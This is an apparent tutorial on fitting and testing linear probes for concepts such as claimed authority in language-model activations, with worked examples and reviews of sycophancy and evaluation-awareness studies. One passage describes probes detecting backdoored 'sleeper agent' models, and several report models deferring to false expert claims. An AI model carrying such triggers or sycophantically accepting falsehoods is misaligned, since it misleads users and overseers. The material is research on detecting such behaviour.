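# Linear Probes for Behavioural Directions in the Residual Stream, and How to Measure Their Selectivity

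## What a linear probe reads from a language model

A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to the internal numbers of a neural network. A large language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces the first word of its answer. To test whether those numbers encode a concept, such as a user's claim to be an expert, a researcher records them for prompts with and without the concept. The researcher then looks for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers have looked for such directions for refusal, harmfulness, deception and authority, meaning how much importance a model gives to a claimed expert, official or verified source.

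Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer of an image classifier, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar research on language to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). Belinkov also reviews criticisms of probing. A probe may memorise its training labels, so some researchers retrain it on random labels as a control. A successful probe also shows that the model's states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property.

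### The residual stream

Suppose a user writes, "I am a doctor. Aspirin is an antibiotic, right?" The statement about aspirin is false, so the model can correct the user or agree. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real tokenisers differ, but if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has twelve positions, with "doctor" at position 4 and the question mark at position 12.

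Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position a transformer keeps a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position for one prompt is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

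$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. Because layers only add to the vector, the activation at layer 20 is the original encoding plus the contributions of twenty layers, and a late layer can still use information that layer 3 added.

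In these models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at position 3 therefore holds nothing about a doctor, because that word comes later. The vector at "doctor" can hold the claim but nothing about aspirin, and the vector at the question mark can hold both. With 12 positions and 32 layers, the prompt yields 12 × 32 = 384 activations, and a probe usually reads one of them. The statement "the model represents authority" is therefore shorthand for a finding at a particular layer and position.

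Many researchers probe the last position, from which the model predicts its next token. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, probed this position on medical exam questions followed by a hint, for example that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, searched for the best position instead. Their trivia questions came with a note that a verified source endorses a given answer. Across five models, the best position for reading the endorsement ranged from the start of the note to the endorsed answer, and the best layer ranged from 5 to 22.

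### Fitting the probe

The researcher writes, say, 500 prompts in which the user claims to be a doctor, labelled $y=1$, and 500 in which nobody claims anything, labelled $y=0$, and sets aside a fifth of them for testing. The model then runs once on each prompt, with its weights unchanged, and a script saves ("caches") the activation at the chosen layer and position. The result is a table of 1,000 labelled rows and 4,096 columns, which can be analysed with ordinary statistics.

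The simplest fit takes two averages. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation on prompts with the claim and $\mu_0$ the mean on prompts without it. The difference-of-means direction, scaled to length one, and the probe score of an activation $h$ are

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s = \frac{d}{\|d\|}, \qquad z = s \cdot h.$$

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of 4,096, with $\mu_1 = (4,5)$ and $\mu_0 = (1,1)$. Then $d = (3,4)$, its length is 5, and $s = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two means score 6.4 and 1.4, so a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new activation $(2,4)$ scores $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.4$, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the new prompt as containing a doctor claim.

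*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) used exactly this construction, with claims that the prompt presents as definite or as an unverified rumour. Kumar and Chopra averaged the shift from no note to a source endorsing the right answer with the shift from no note to a source endorsing the wrong one. This should keep the direction from tracking whether the endorsed answer is true but, as they point out, it does not separate authority from the mere presence of an endorsement.

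Logistic regression, the other common method, learns the weights by trial and correction. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the total penalty

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

which grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. The direction is $w/\|w\|$, and it usually differs from the difference of means, because logistic regression also takes account of how the activations spread around their averages.

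With thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of prompts, either method can score well on the prompts it was fitted to, so the last step is to test it on the prompts set aside at the start. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, followed all these steps for cognitive biases such as anchoring, using 214 to 3,000 prompt pairs for each family of biases and final-token activations from all 80 layers. They held out 20% of the data and added five-fold cross-validation, which repeats the fit five times and tests on a different fifth each time. Their first probes labelled over 99% of held-out prompts correctly, but only the control prompts included an instruction to think carefully, and the probes had learned to detect that instruction. Testing on held-out data didn't expose the problem because the held-out prompts had the same flaw.

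### Ten scores

The table gives invented scores for ten held-out prompts, each containing a false medical statement. The last column becomes relevant later.

| Probe score | User claims to be a doctor | Model accepts the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | yes | yes |
| 5.4 | yes | no |
| 4.9 | yes | no |
| 4.5 | no | no |
| 4.2 | yes | yes |
| 3.3 | no | no |
| 3.0 | yes | yes |
| 2.8 | no | no |
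| 2.1 | no | yes |
| 1.6 | no | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Five prompts with the claim and five without make 25 pairs. The scores 6.1, 5.4 and 4.9 are each higher than those of all five prompts without the claim, 4.2 is higher than four of them, and 3.0 is higher than three. The prompt with the claim therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

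AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but acting on a probe's scores requires one. At a threshold of 3.9, the probe catches four of the five doctor claims. It also flags one of the five examples without the concept, the prompt that scores 4.5, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 catches all five claims but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 4.7 eliminates false positives but misses two claims. With only five negatives, the rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so a test set this small gives very little information about rare false positives.

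A classifier's AUROC can be respectable but still too low for its intended use. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies what models do when a user challenges their answer. Its classifiers predicted whether the model's first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, but using them to decide where to intervene raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### Cue labels and behaviour labels

The doctor column is a cue label, which records what the prompt contains. The last column is a behaviour label, which records what the model then does. In the invented data the two are related, since the model accepts the false statement in three of the five prompts with the claim and one of the five without. Yet the score predicts acceptance no better than chance. Pairing each of the four accepted statements with each of the six rejected ones gives 24 pairs, and the accepted statement scores higher in 12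 of them, an AUROC of 0.5. Within each group, the prompts where the model accepts the statement happen to score slightly lower, which cancels the difference between the groups.

The fitting procedure allows this result because the probe was trained on whether each prompt mentions a doctor, not on how the model answered. Its training labels therefore don't distinguish doctor prompts where the model defers from those where it corrects, a difference that may depend on how firmly the model has learned the fact. An activation can also hold information that later layers never use.

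In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations in three chat models tended to group prompts by harmfulness at one token and by the model's behaviour at a later one. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, part of the fixed formatting that follows every instruction. They focused on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests mostly lay near other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they lay near accepted harmless requests, though in one model this happened only in later layers. A harmfulness probe and a refusal probe, applied a few tokens apart, can therefore give different answers for the same prompt and both be correct.

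The gap can be wider for authority, because a claim of expertise does not always change behaviour. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users state a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts ("I am a professor..."). Seven models agreed with a wrong opinion given without any claim of expertise 63.7% of the time on average, and the claimed level of expertise changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. Joswin and colleagues found the opposite with their medical hints. A wrong hint from a board-certified physician lowered accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34% in three models, and the same hint from a first-year student lowered it much less. Their hints came after the question and attributed the answer to a third person, while Wang and colleagues' users described their own expertise. The questions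 and most of the models also differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

Two sets of activations can overlap in most of 4,096 dimensions and still separate cleanly along one, which a linear probe is designed to find. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not encode the user's expertise at all therefore seems too strong, since they base it on the large overlap between activations for the three expertise levels.

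Researchers can also fit a direction to behaviour labels from the start. *COMPASS* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, and *Room to Reconsider* compares right answers that the model kept under pressure with those it gave up. Such labels have their own confound, since the questions on which a model gives up a right answer are probably also the ones it was least sure about.

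### Three claims about a direction

Researchers make three claims for a direction $s$, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the direction detects the concept: scores along it separate prompts with the concept from prompts without it. Another is that adding it changes behaviour. Here the experimenter steers the model, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha s$ while it runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The remaining claim is that removing it changes behaviour. Projection removal, also called ablation, subtracts the activation's component along the direction:

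$$h' = h - (s \cdot h)\, s.$$

In the two-coordinate example, the activation $(2,4)$ becomes $(-0.64, 0.48)$, whose probe score is zero.

Detection alone can be enough for a monitor. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues probed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the data used to fit it.

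But a direction that detects a property may not control the model's behaviour. Shih and colleagues fitted authority directions on facts about countries or about US states and applied each to the other set. The directions separated high-authority from low-authority prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Intervening along them at any single layer shifted the model's choice between the prompt's claim and its own knowledge by at most 0.038, whereas the wording itself shifted it by 0.45 to 0.49. In Kumar and Chopra's experiments, adding or removing the authority direction changed answers in four of five models. In the fifth, Gemma-4, the direction tracked the endorsement, but neither intervention had a reliable effect.

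Adding a direction to the activation and removing it can both give misleading results. Adding it strongly enough may change the output even if the unedited model never uses that direction. Removing it may change nothing because the same information remains elsewhere in the activation, so Barez and colleagues caution against treating a null result as proof that the model doesn't use the direction. Results also conflict between papers. Joswin and colleagues added an averaged hint direction to prompts without a hint and flipped at most 7% of answers, no better than a random vector, although a vector computed separately for each question flipped 63% to 82%. Kumar and Chopra's averaged direction had a much larger effect in most of their models, but they report the layer and strength with the largest effect in each sweep, which somewhat inflates the result.

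## Writing prompts that isolate authority

A difference-of-means direction includes everything that differs, on average, between the two groups of prompts. As a rough approximation, suppose that each property $k$ of a prompt, such as a job title or a confident tone, adds its own vector $v_k$ to the activation, in proportion to how much of the property the prompt has. Then

$$\mu_1-\mu_0=\sum_k (\bar x_{k,1}-\bar x_{k,0})\,v_k,$$

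where $\bar x_{k,1}$ and $\bar x_{k,0}$ are the average amounts of property $k$ in prompts with and without the concept. A property drops out only if its two averages are equal. What a probe can learn therefore depends on the contrast set, the matched prompts that should differ only in the concept. More data doesn't repair a flawed set, because ten thousand prompts with the same flaw only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Logistic regression has the same problem, since it puts weight on any property that helps to predict the label.

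Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed how large the effect can be, using probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. Researchers usually fit such probes on benchmark questions and real chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a rigid format, often with lettered options. Devbunova added two sets whose format doesn't match their source: opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like conversation, and chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of each set that two logistic regression probes classified as "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

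| Prompts used to fit the probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The two rows used the same model and fitting method but different prompts, and the first probe turned out to detect the format. The probe fitted on all four sets may not detect evaluations either. Both kinds of chat message came from one collection, ShareGPT, and neither kind of test item did, so a probe that detected ShareGPT's subject matter would score just as well. The probe fitted on all four sets also had an advantage because it was trained on other prompts from those sets.

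### What changes along with authority

Suppose a researcher compares these two prompts:

- "Is aspirin an antibiotic?"
- "I am the chief physician here and I am certain that aspirin is an antibiotic. Confirm this immediately."

The longer prompt claims authority, but several other things change with it:

- It contains a job title. A probe could respond to any occupation, or to medical vocabulary.
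- It endorses an answer, while the short prompt only asks.
- It has 18 words instead of 4.
- It sounds confident ("I am certain").
- It sounds urgent ("immediately").
- The answer it endorses is false. If every authority prompt in the set endorses a false answer, the probe may respond to the conflict with what the model has learned.

Length is the easiest of these to equalise. In Devbunova's data, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per set. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. If a word count separates the doctor prompts as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not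 evidence that it detects authority.

Tone is harder to separate from authority, because people tend to sound more certain when they have authority. In one of the models that Shih and colleagues tested, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted the model's answers by only about 0.01. Tone may therefore have little effect on that model's behaviour, but a probe can still detect a difference that doesn't show in the answers. Kumar and Chopra compared their authority direction with directions for the pleasantness and emotional intensity of words. The cosines were at most 0.103 in absolute value, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they lie along the same line. This makes emotional tone an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out certainty, since "the answer is B" is certain without being emotional.

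Removing one difference between two groups of prompts can introduce another. Huang and colleagues' first probes had detected an added instruction, so they gave both groups a passage of "reasoning guidance", which encouraged the model to rely on a mental shortcut in one group and discouraged this in the other. Probe accuracy remained between 93.9% and 99.8% across the four families of biases. However, all four discouraging passages they print contain the words "not reliably", so a probe could score well by detecting that phrase.

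Artefacts can also hide a confound. The language model that rewrote chat messages for Devbunova sometimes added an answer. The format-sensitive probe flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when these answers were included, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

### How the authority studies built their prompts

Kumar and Chopra wrote three forms of each trivia question. In the neutral form, N, the model sees a question and two possible answers, for example Uranus and Saturn for the planet that the moon Ophelia orbits. Form C adds a note before the question: "According to the verified source, the answer is Uranus." Form W has the same note with Saturn, the wrong answer. They fitted a separate direction for each of five models, using 275, 311, 791, 842 and 1,808 questions, because they kept only questions for which they could parse the model's answers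 to all three forms. The direction is the average of the two source means minus the neutral mean, scaled to length one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_C+\mu_W}{2}-\mu_N,\qquad \hat v_{\text{auth}}=\frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

To see what this captures, let $e$ be the vector that any endorsement adds, $a$ the vector that a verified source adds, and $t$ the vector for the truth of the endorsed answer, which changes sign when the answer is false. Then

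$$\mu_C-\mu_N=e+a+t,\qquad \mu_W-\mu_N=e+a-t,$$

and the average of the two is $d=e+a$. Truth cancels, but $e$ and $a$ stay together, because none of the three forms endorses an answer without naming a verified source. This is the limitation that Kumar and Chopra themselves acknowledge. In Gemma-4 the endorsement seems to dominate, since the fitted direction has a cosine of about 0.93 with a generic direction for the presence of a source note.

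A fourth form, such as "Note: The answer is Saturn", would separate the two vectors, because subtracting it from form W leaves only $a$. Kumar and Chopra did write a series of graded notes for their behavioural tests, from "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y" to "According to the verified source, it is X". But the weak note is also more hesitant ("might be") and names the correct answer, which the strong note doesn't. If a model follows the strong note more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

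The reading position raises a similar problem. A neutral prompt has no note, so no token in it corresponds to the end of the endorsement. If a probe reads different tokens in the two groups, it can separate the groups by the tokens alone. Kumar and Chopra say in their appendix that they aligned the three forms at the first content token of the model's reply, but most of the positions they list for the fitted directions are inside the note. It is hard to tell how they handled the neutral prompts at those positions.

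#### A source against a user

Their second comparison keeps the endorsement and changes who makes it. The source prompt has the usual note with the wrong answer. The user prompt gives the question, then "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" and the same wrong answer. Subtracting the neutral mean from each gives a source direction and a user direction. Both directions still contain $e$. The prompts also differ in wording and cue position as well as speaker, and "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified".

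Kumar and Chopra therefore built another direction from 800 questions, averaging activations over all the tokens of the cue. Let $s$ be the shift from the neutral mean to the source mean, and $u$ the shift from the neutral mean to the user mean. They computed what the two shifts share, $m$, and removed it from their difference:

$$m=\frac{s+u}{2},\qquad d=(s-u)-\frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{\|m\|^2}\,m.$$

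Scaling $d$ to length one gives the direction. Suppose, for example, that the first of two coordinates measures how strongly a prompt registers as an endorsement and the second represents who is speaking. Let $s=(6,1)$ and $u=(2,-1)$. The plain difference is $(4,2)$, which mostly reflects the source's stronger endorsement. Subtracting the shared part, $m=(4,0)$, leaves $d=(0,2)$, which reflects only who is speaking. The subtraction removes too much if a model represents authority partly as a stronger endorsement.

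They repeated the test with three wordings and with the cue before or after the question. In the most closely matched wording, both prompts contain "The speaker states," followed by the same claim, and only the preceding description of the speaker changes, from "a verified expert source" to "the user". But this user no longer claims any expertise, so the prompts differ in both the speaker and the level of expertise.

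#### Graded expertise

Joswin and colleagues kept the whole sentence fixed except for the person's title. From the activations for a single question $q$ they computed two vectors,

$$v_{\text{hint}}=h_q^{\text{physician}}-h_q^{\text{no hint}},\qquad v_{\text{auth}}=h_q^{\text{physician}}-h_q^{\text{first-year student}}.$$

In the notation above, $v_{\text{hint}}$ contains $e+a$, like Kumar and Chopra's direction. The endorsement cancels in $v_{\text{auth}}$ because the physician and the student both endorse the same wrong letter. This leaves the difference between the two titles, which includes more than authority. For instance, only one title contains the word "student".

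Using more titles makes this kind of shortcut less likely. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tests eleven models on four datasets, with nine prompts for each question. One prompt has no endorsement. In the other eight, a person at one of four levels of expertise endorses either the right answer or a wrong one. The levels run from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, from undergraduate law student to senior legal counsel, and from high-school student to professor. A direction that ranked all four levels correctly in all three fields would probably not depend on one word.

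Mammen and colleagues fitted their direction to a different set of prompts. For each of about 30 questions per field, they wrote four versions of the correct answer, in styles matching the four levels, which gave 120 prompts per field. The direction for the science questions is $\mu_{\text{professor}}-\mu_{\text{high-schooler}}$. No prompt mentions a title or an endorser, and all the answers are correct, which removes three of the confounds in the naive pair. Other confounds grow, because the styles differ by design in technical depth, confidence and tone. Subtracting this direction made models less susceptible to misleading experts, which suggests that the models represent expert style and expert titles in partly similar ways, but it doesn't show which aspect of the style matters.

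#### The same claim as fact or rumour

Shih and colleagues kept the claim fixed and changed only whether the prompt calls it "definitely" true or "an unverified rumor". They fitted the direction only on prompts whose claim agrees with what the model learned in training, such as a claim that grass is green, and then tested it on false claims. Because the fitting prompts contain no conflict, the direction cannot simply track whether the model accepts a claim that contradicts what it learned. They also balanced the colours across the high- and low-authority prompts so that colour could not predict authority.

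For colours, Shih and colleagues used 200 fitting prompts at each authority level, covering 36 things, and 400 pairs of prompts with false claims. A second task asked what objects are made of, with 192 fitting pairs about 48 objects and tests on 84 others. The main weakness of these prompts is that "definitely" and "rumor" describe how reliable a claim is, without mentioning an expert or an institution. Shih and colleagues therefore wrote further prompts that vary the credibility of the source, the cited evidence, the degree of consensus or the speaker's confidence.

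#### Labels from obedience

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) used behaviour labels. Each prompt contains two instructions that the model cannot both follow, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. The instructions come from roles of different rank: the system message and the user, a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. Zeng generated 120,000 such prompts and labelled each by whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obeyed the higher-ranking role, the lower-ranking role or neither. Zeng then trained three-class logistic regressions to predict the label from the activation at the prompt's last token, one for each of three points in every layer.

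Every prompt contains both ranks, so the presence of an authority cannot predict the label, but the model's preferences can. Zeng cites earlier research in which models often ignored the roles and favoured, for example, longer outputs. A model that prefers long answers will obey the CEO whenever the CEO asks for one, so a probe could predict obedience from which role asks for what. Swapping the instructions between the roles wouldn't solve this, because the label would flip too. A researcher would need to compare obedience and disobedience among prompts that give the same instructions to the same roles.

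### Eight prompts on one question

The following set combines several of these ideas. Every prompt ends with the same question, "Is aspirin an antibiotic?", so a probe at the last position reads the same token each time.

| | Opening of the prompt | Authority | Endorsement | Tone | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I am a doctor. I think aspirin is an antibiotic. | yes | yes | tentative | none (the basic case) |
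| B | I am a patient. I think aspirin is an antibiotic. | no | yes | tentative | presence of an endorsement, false answer |
| C | I am a doctor. I know aspirin is an antibiotic. | yes | yes | confident | tentative tone, which would otherwise go with every endorsing doctor |
| D | I am a patient. I know aspirin is an antibiotic. | no | yes | confident | confident tone |
| E | I am a doctor. I have a question about aspirin. | yes | no | neutral | the need for an endorsement: the prompt mentions a doctor who endorses nothing |
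| F | I am a patient. I have a question about aspirin. | no | no | neutral | topic and length, as the match for E |
| G | I am a plumber. I think aspirin is an antibiotic. | no | yes | tentative | job titles in general |
| H | I am not a doctor. I think aspirin is an antibiotic. | no | yes | tentative | the word "doctor" |

The first seven openings have ten words each and H has eleven. Prompts A to F give three matched pairs, and the direction is the average of their differences:

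$$d=\tfrac13\big[(h_A-h_B)+(h_C-h_D)+(h_E-h_F)\big].$$

Suppose authority adds 2 to a prompt's score along some direction, an endorsement adds 3 and a confident tone adds 1. Prompts A to F then score 5, 3, 6, 4, 2 and 0. C has all three features and F has none, so they differ by 6, and only a third of that difference comes from authority. The matched pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F) each differ by 2, which is the contribution of authority alone.

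Real activations may not add up so neatly, so the three differences are worth looking at separately. If A differs from B, and C from D, but E hardly differs from F, the direction represents an expert's endorsement rather than an expert's presence. Either could be worth studying, but they support different claims.

The researcher can use prompts G and H either to test the direction or to fit it. If they are left out of the fitting, a direction for authority should give both of them scores close to B's. A high score for G, the plumber prompt, suggests that the direction tracks occupations, and a high score for H suggests that it tracks the word "doctor". Including them in the fitting as examples without authority makes the probe less likely to use these features, but the prompts can then no longer test it. Including H also creates a new confound, since "not" then appears only in prompts without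 authority. A prompt such as "I am a doctor, not a patient" would balance it.

All the endorsements in the table are false. Replacing "aspirin" with "penicillin" throughout makes them true, and using both versions cancels the effect of the answer's truth on the direction, as in Kumar and Chopra's design. Urgency cannot affect the direction because none of the prompts is urgent, but this also means the set can't be used to test the probe on urgent prompts. Adding "This is urgent" to half the prompts in every cell cancels the effect of urgency just as well, and the set then includes both urgent and non-urgent prompts.

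One question with one pair of titles is still far too little. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds such directions on request. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word that carries the concept. The pairs vary in sentence structure, profession and subject area so that the direction doesn't depend on one kind of sentence. For authority, the pairs could contrast a judge with a defendant, or a government agency with an anonymous website.

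Finally, the researcher should inspect the tokens that the model receives. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a pipeline that inserted the start-of-text token twice. With this error, a probe on Mistral-7B performed at chance (AUROC 0.534). Correcting the error changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer, but the corrected result lacks the controls needed to interpret it.

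### Splits by topic and template

Suppose the researcher writes the eight prompts for 100 questions in five templates, which gives 4,000 prompts. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the details, such as "I am a [role]. I think [claim]." Researchers usually then set aside a random 20% for testing, but this leaves prompts similar to nearly every test prompt in the training data. For any test prompt, the chance that the seven others with the same question and template are also in the test set is about $0.2^7$, or 1 in 78,000. The wording "I am a doctor. I think..." also appears in training with about 80 of the 100 questions, always with the same label. A probe that had learned only to recognise this wording would pass the test.

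Recognising the question can also make a probe's accuracy misleadingly low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. When a random split separated pairs between the training and test sets, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 0.56. Probably the probe had partly memorised individual examples and so gave each test prompt the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong.

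Splitting by topic keeps all prompts about one question, or better one subject, on the same side. It prevents a probe from passing or failing because it recognises the question, but the wording still recurs. Splitting by template holds out whole wordings, so that a probe trained on "I am a doctor" has to classify "According to the official guideline". With 80 questions and four templates for training, the example gives 2,560 training prompts and three separate tests:

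| Test set | Questions | Templates | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, familiar wording | 20 | 4 | 640 |
| Familiar topics, new wording | 80 | 1 | 640 |
| New topics, new wording | 20 | 1 | 160 |

If accuracy holds up on new topics but falls on new wording, the probe probably depends on the wording.

The same reasoning applies to anything that many examples share. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identify which hidden concept a model learned through fine-tuning. Cross-validation placed activations from the same fine-tuned model in both the training and test sets. The paper therefore cautions that the probes' high accuracy may partly reflect stable signatures of the individual models.

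The authority studies vary in how strictly they separate fitting from testing. Shih and colleagues tested the material direction on new objects but the colour direction on the same 36 things they had used to fit it. They also used their different kinds of authority cue as a template split, estimating a direction from one kind and testing it on the others. With five kinds of cue, such a test has only five independent examples of wording, however many prompts each kind contains. The same limit applies to the 4,000 prompts above, which cover 100 questions but use only five templates, so the researcher should hold out each template in turn and report the five results separately.

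## What a probe direction means mathematically

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on a balanced contrast set. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two groups of prompts, while the difference of means estimates how the activation changes when the concept is present. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the first kind of vector a filter and the second a pattern. A filter extracts a signal from many measurements, while a pattern gives the strength of the signal in each one. Haufe and colleagues were concerned that neuroscientists often treated a large classifier weight as evidence that a brain region takes part in a task, although a region unrelated to the task can also receive a large weight.

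### Filters and patterns

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Let $s=+1$ if the user claims to be a doctor and $s=-1$ otherwise. Let $n$ be the formality of the prompt, which follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of the claim. The model encodes both as

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

Only $x_1$ depends on the claim, but it also varies with formality. Subtracting $x_2$ removes the effect of formality, since $x_1-x_2=s$. The weights $(1,-1)$ therefore classify every prompt correctly, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the claim. For example, a very informal prompt from a doctor, with $n=-1.5$, has the activation $(-0.5,-1.5)$. Its $x_1$ is negative, as if there were no claim, but $x_1-x_2$ is still 1.

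The mean activation is $(1,0)$ with the claim and $(-1,0)$ without it, so the difference of means points along $(1,0)$. The score along this direction is $s+n$, and a threshold of zero misclassifies a doctor prompt whenever $n$ is below $-1$. The accuracy is $\Phi(1)\approx 84\%$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

So $(1,-1)$ is the better filter, but $(1,0)$ is the pattern. The distinction matters for steering. Adding $(1,0)$ to an activation raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged. The pattern of formality is $(1,1)$, and

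$$(1,-1)=2\,(1,0)-(1,1),$$

so adding the filter raises $s$ by 2 and also lowers the formality by 1.

Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a filter $w$ into its pattern $a$. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations times the weights. In the example,

$$a\propto\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

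Each entry of the product is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's score. Here $x_1$ rises with the score and $x_2$ is uncorrelated with it, so the second entry is zero.

A coordinate without the signal can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two class means differ only in $x_1$, but the best linear classifier has the weights $(1,2)$. They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The patterns they computed from logistic regression weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, while the weights themselves correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was active.

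The gap is at least as wide in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 logistic regression probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three layers in each of two models. They copied single activations from a written chain of reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and the probes predicted whether this would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore too general in stating that probe directions approximate the difference between class means.

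Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means. A high cosine is expected, because $\Sigma w$ is exactly proportional to the difference of means for a probe fitted by least squares, whatever the data, and logistic regression usually comes close. The agreement confirms that the conversion works, but not that either vector represents the intended concept.

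### When the difference of means absorbs another feature

The difference of means was the right pattern above because formality was independent of the claim. Suppose instead that doctors in the contrast set tend to sound confident. Let $t=+1$ for a confident tone and $-1$ for a tentative one, and let $t$ equal $s$ in 80% of prompts. The model encodes the claim and the tone in separate coordinates:

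$$x_1=s,\qquad x_2=t.$$

Among doctor prompts, the average of $t$ is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and among the others it is $-0.6$. The difference of means is $(2,1.2)$, which points along $(1,0.6)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The filter $(1,0)$ is correct here, and multiplying it by the covariance matrix spoils it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

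| | Claim's own direction | Best filter | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, independent of the claim, affects both coordinates | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Tone, correlated with the claim, has its own coordinate | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) |

A probe can classify every example correctly even if its score also depends on tone. Confident and tentative doctors score 1.6 and 0.4 along $(1,0.6)$, while confident and tentative non-doctors score −0.4 and −1.6. A threshold of zero classifies all four correctly, although changing the tone alone shifts the score by 1.2.

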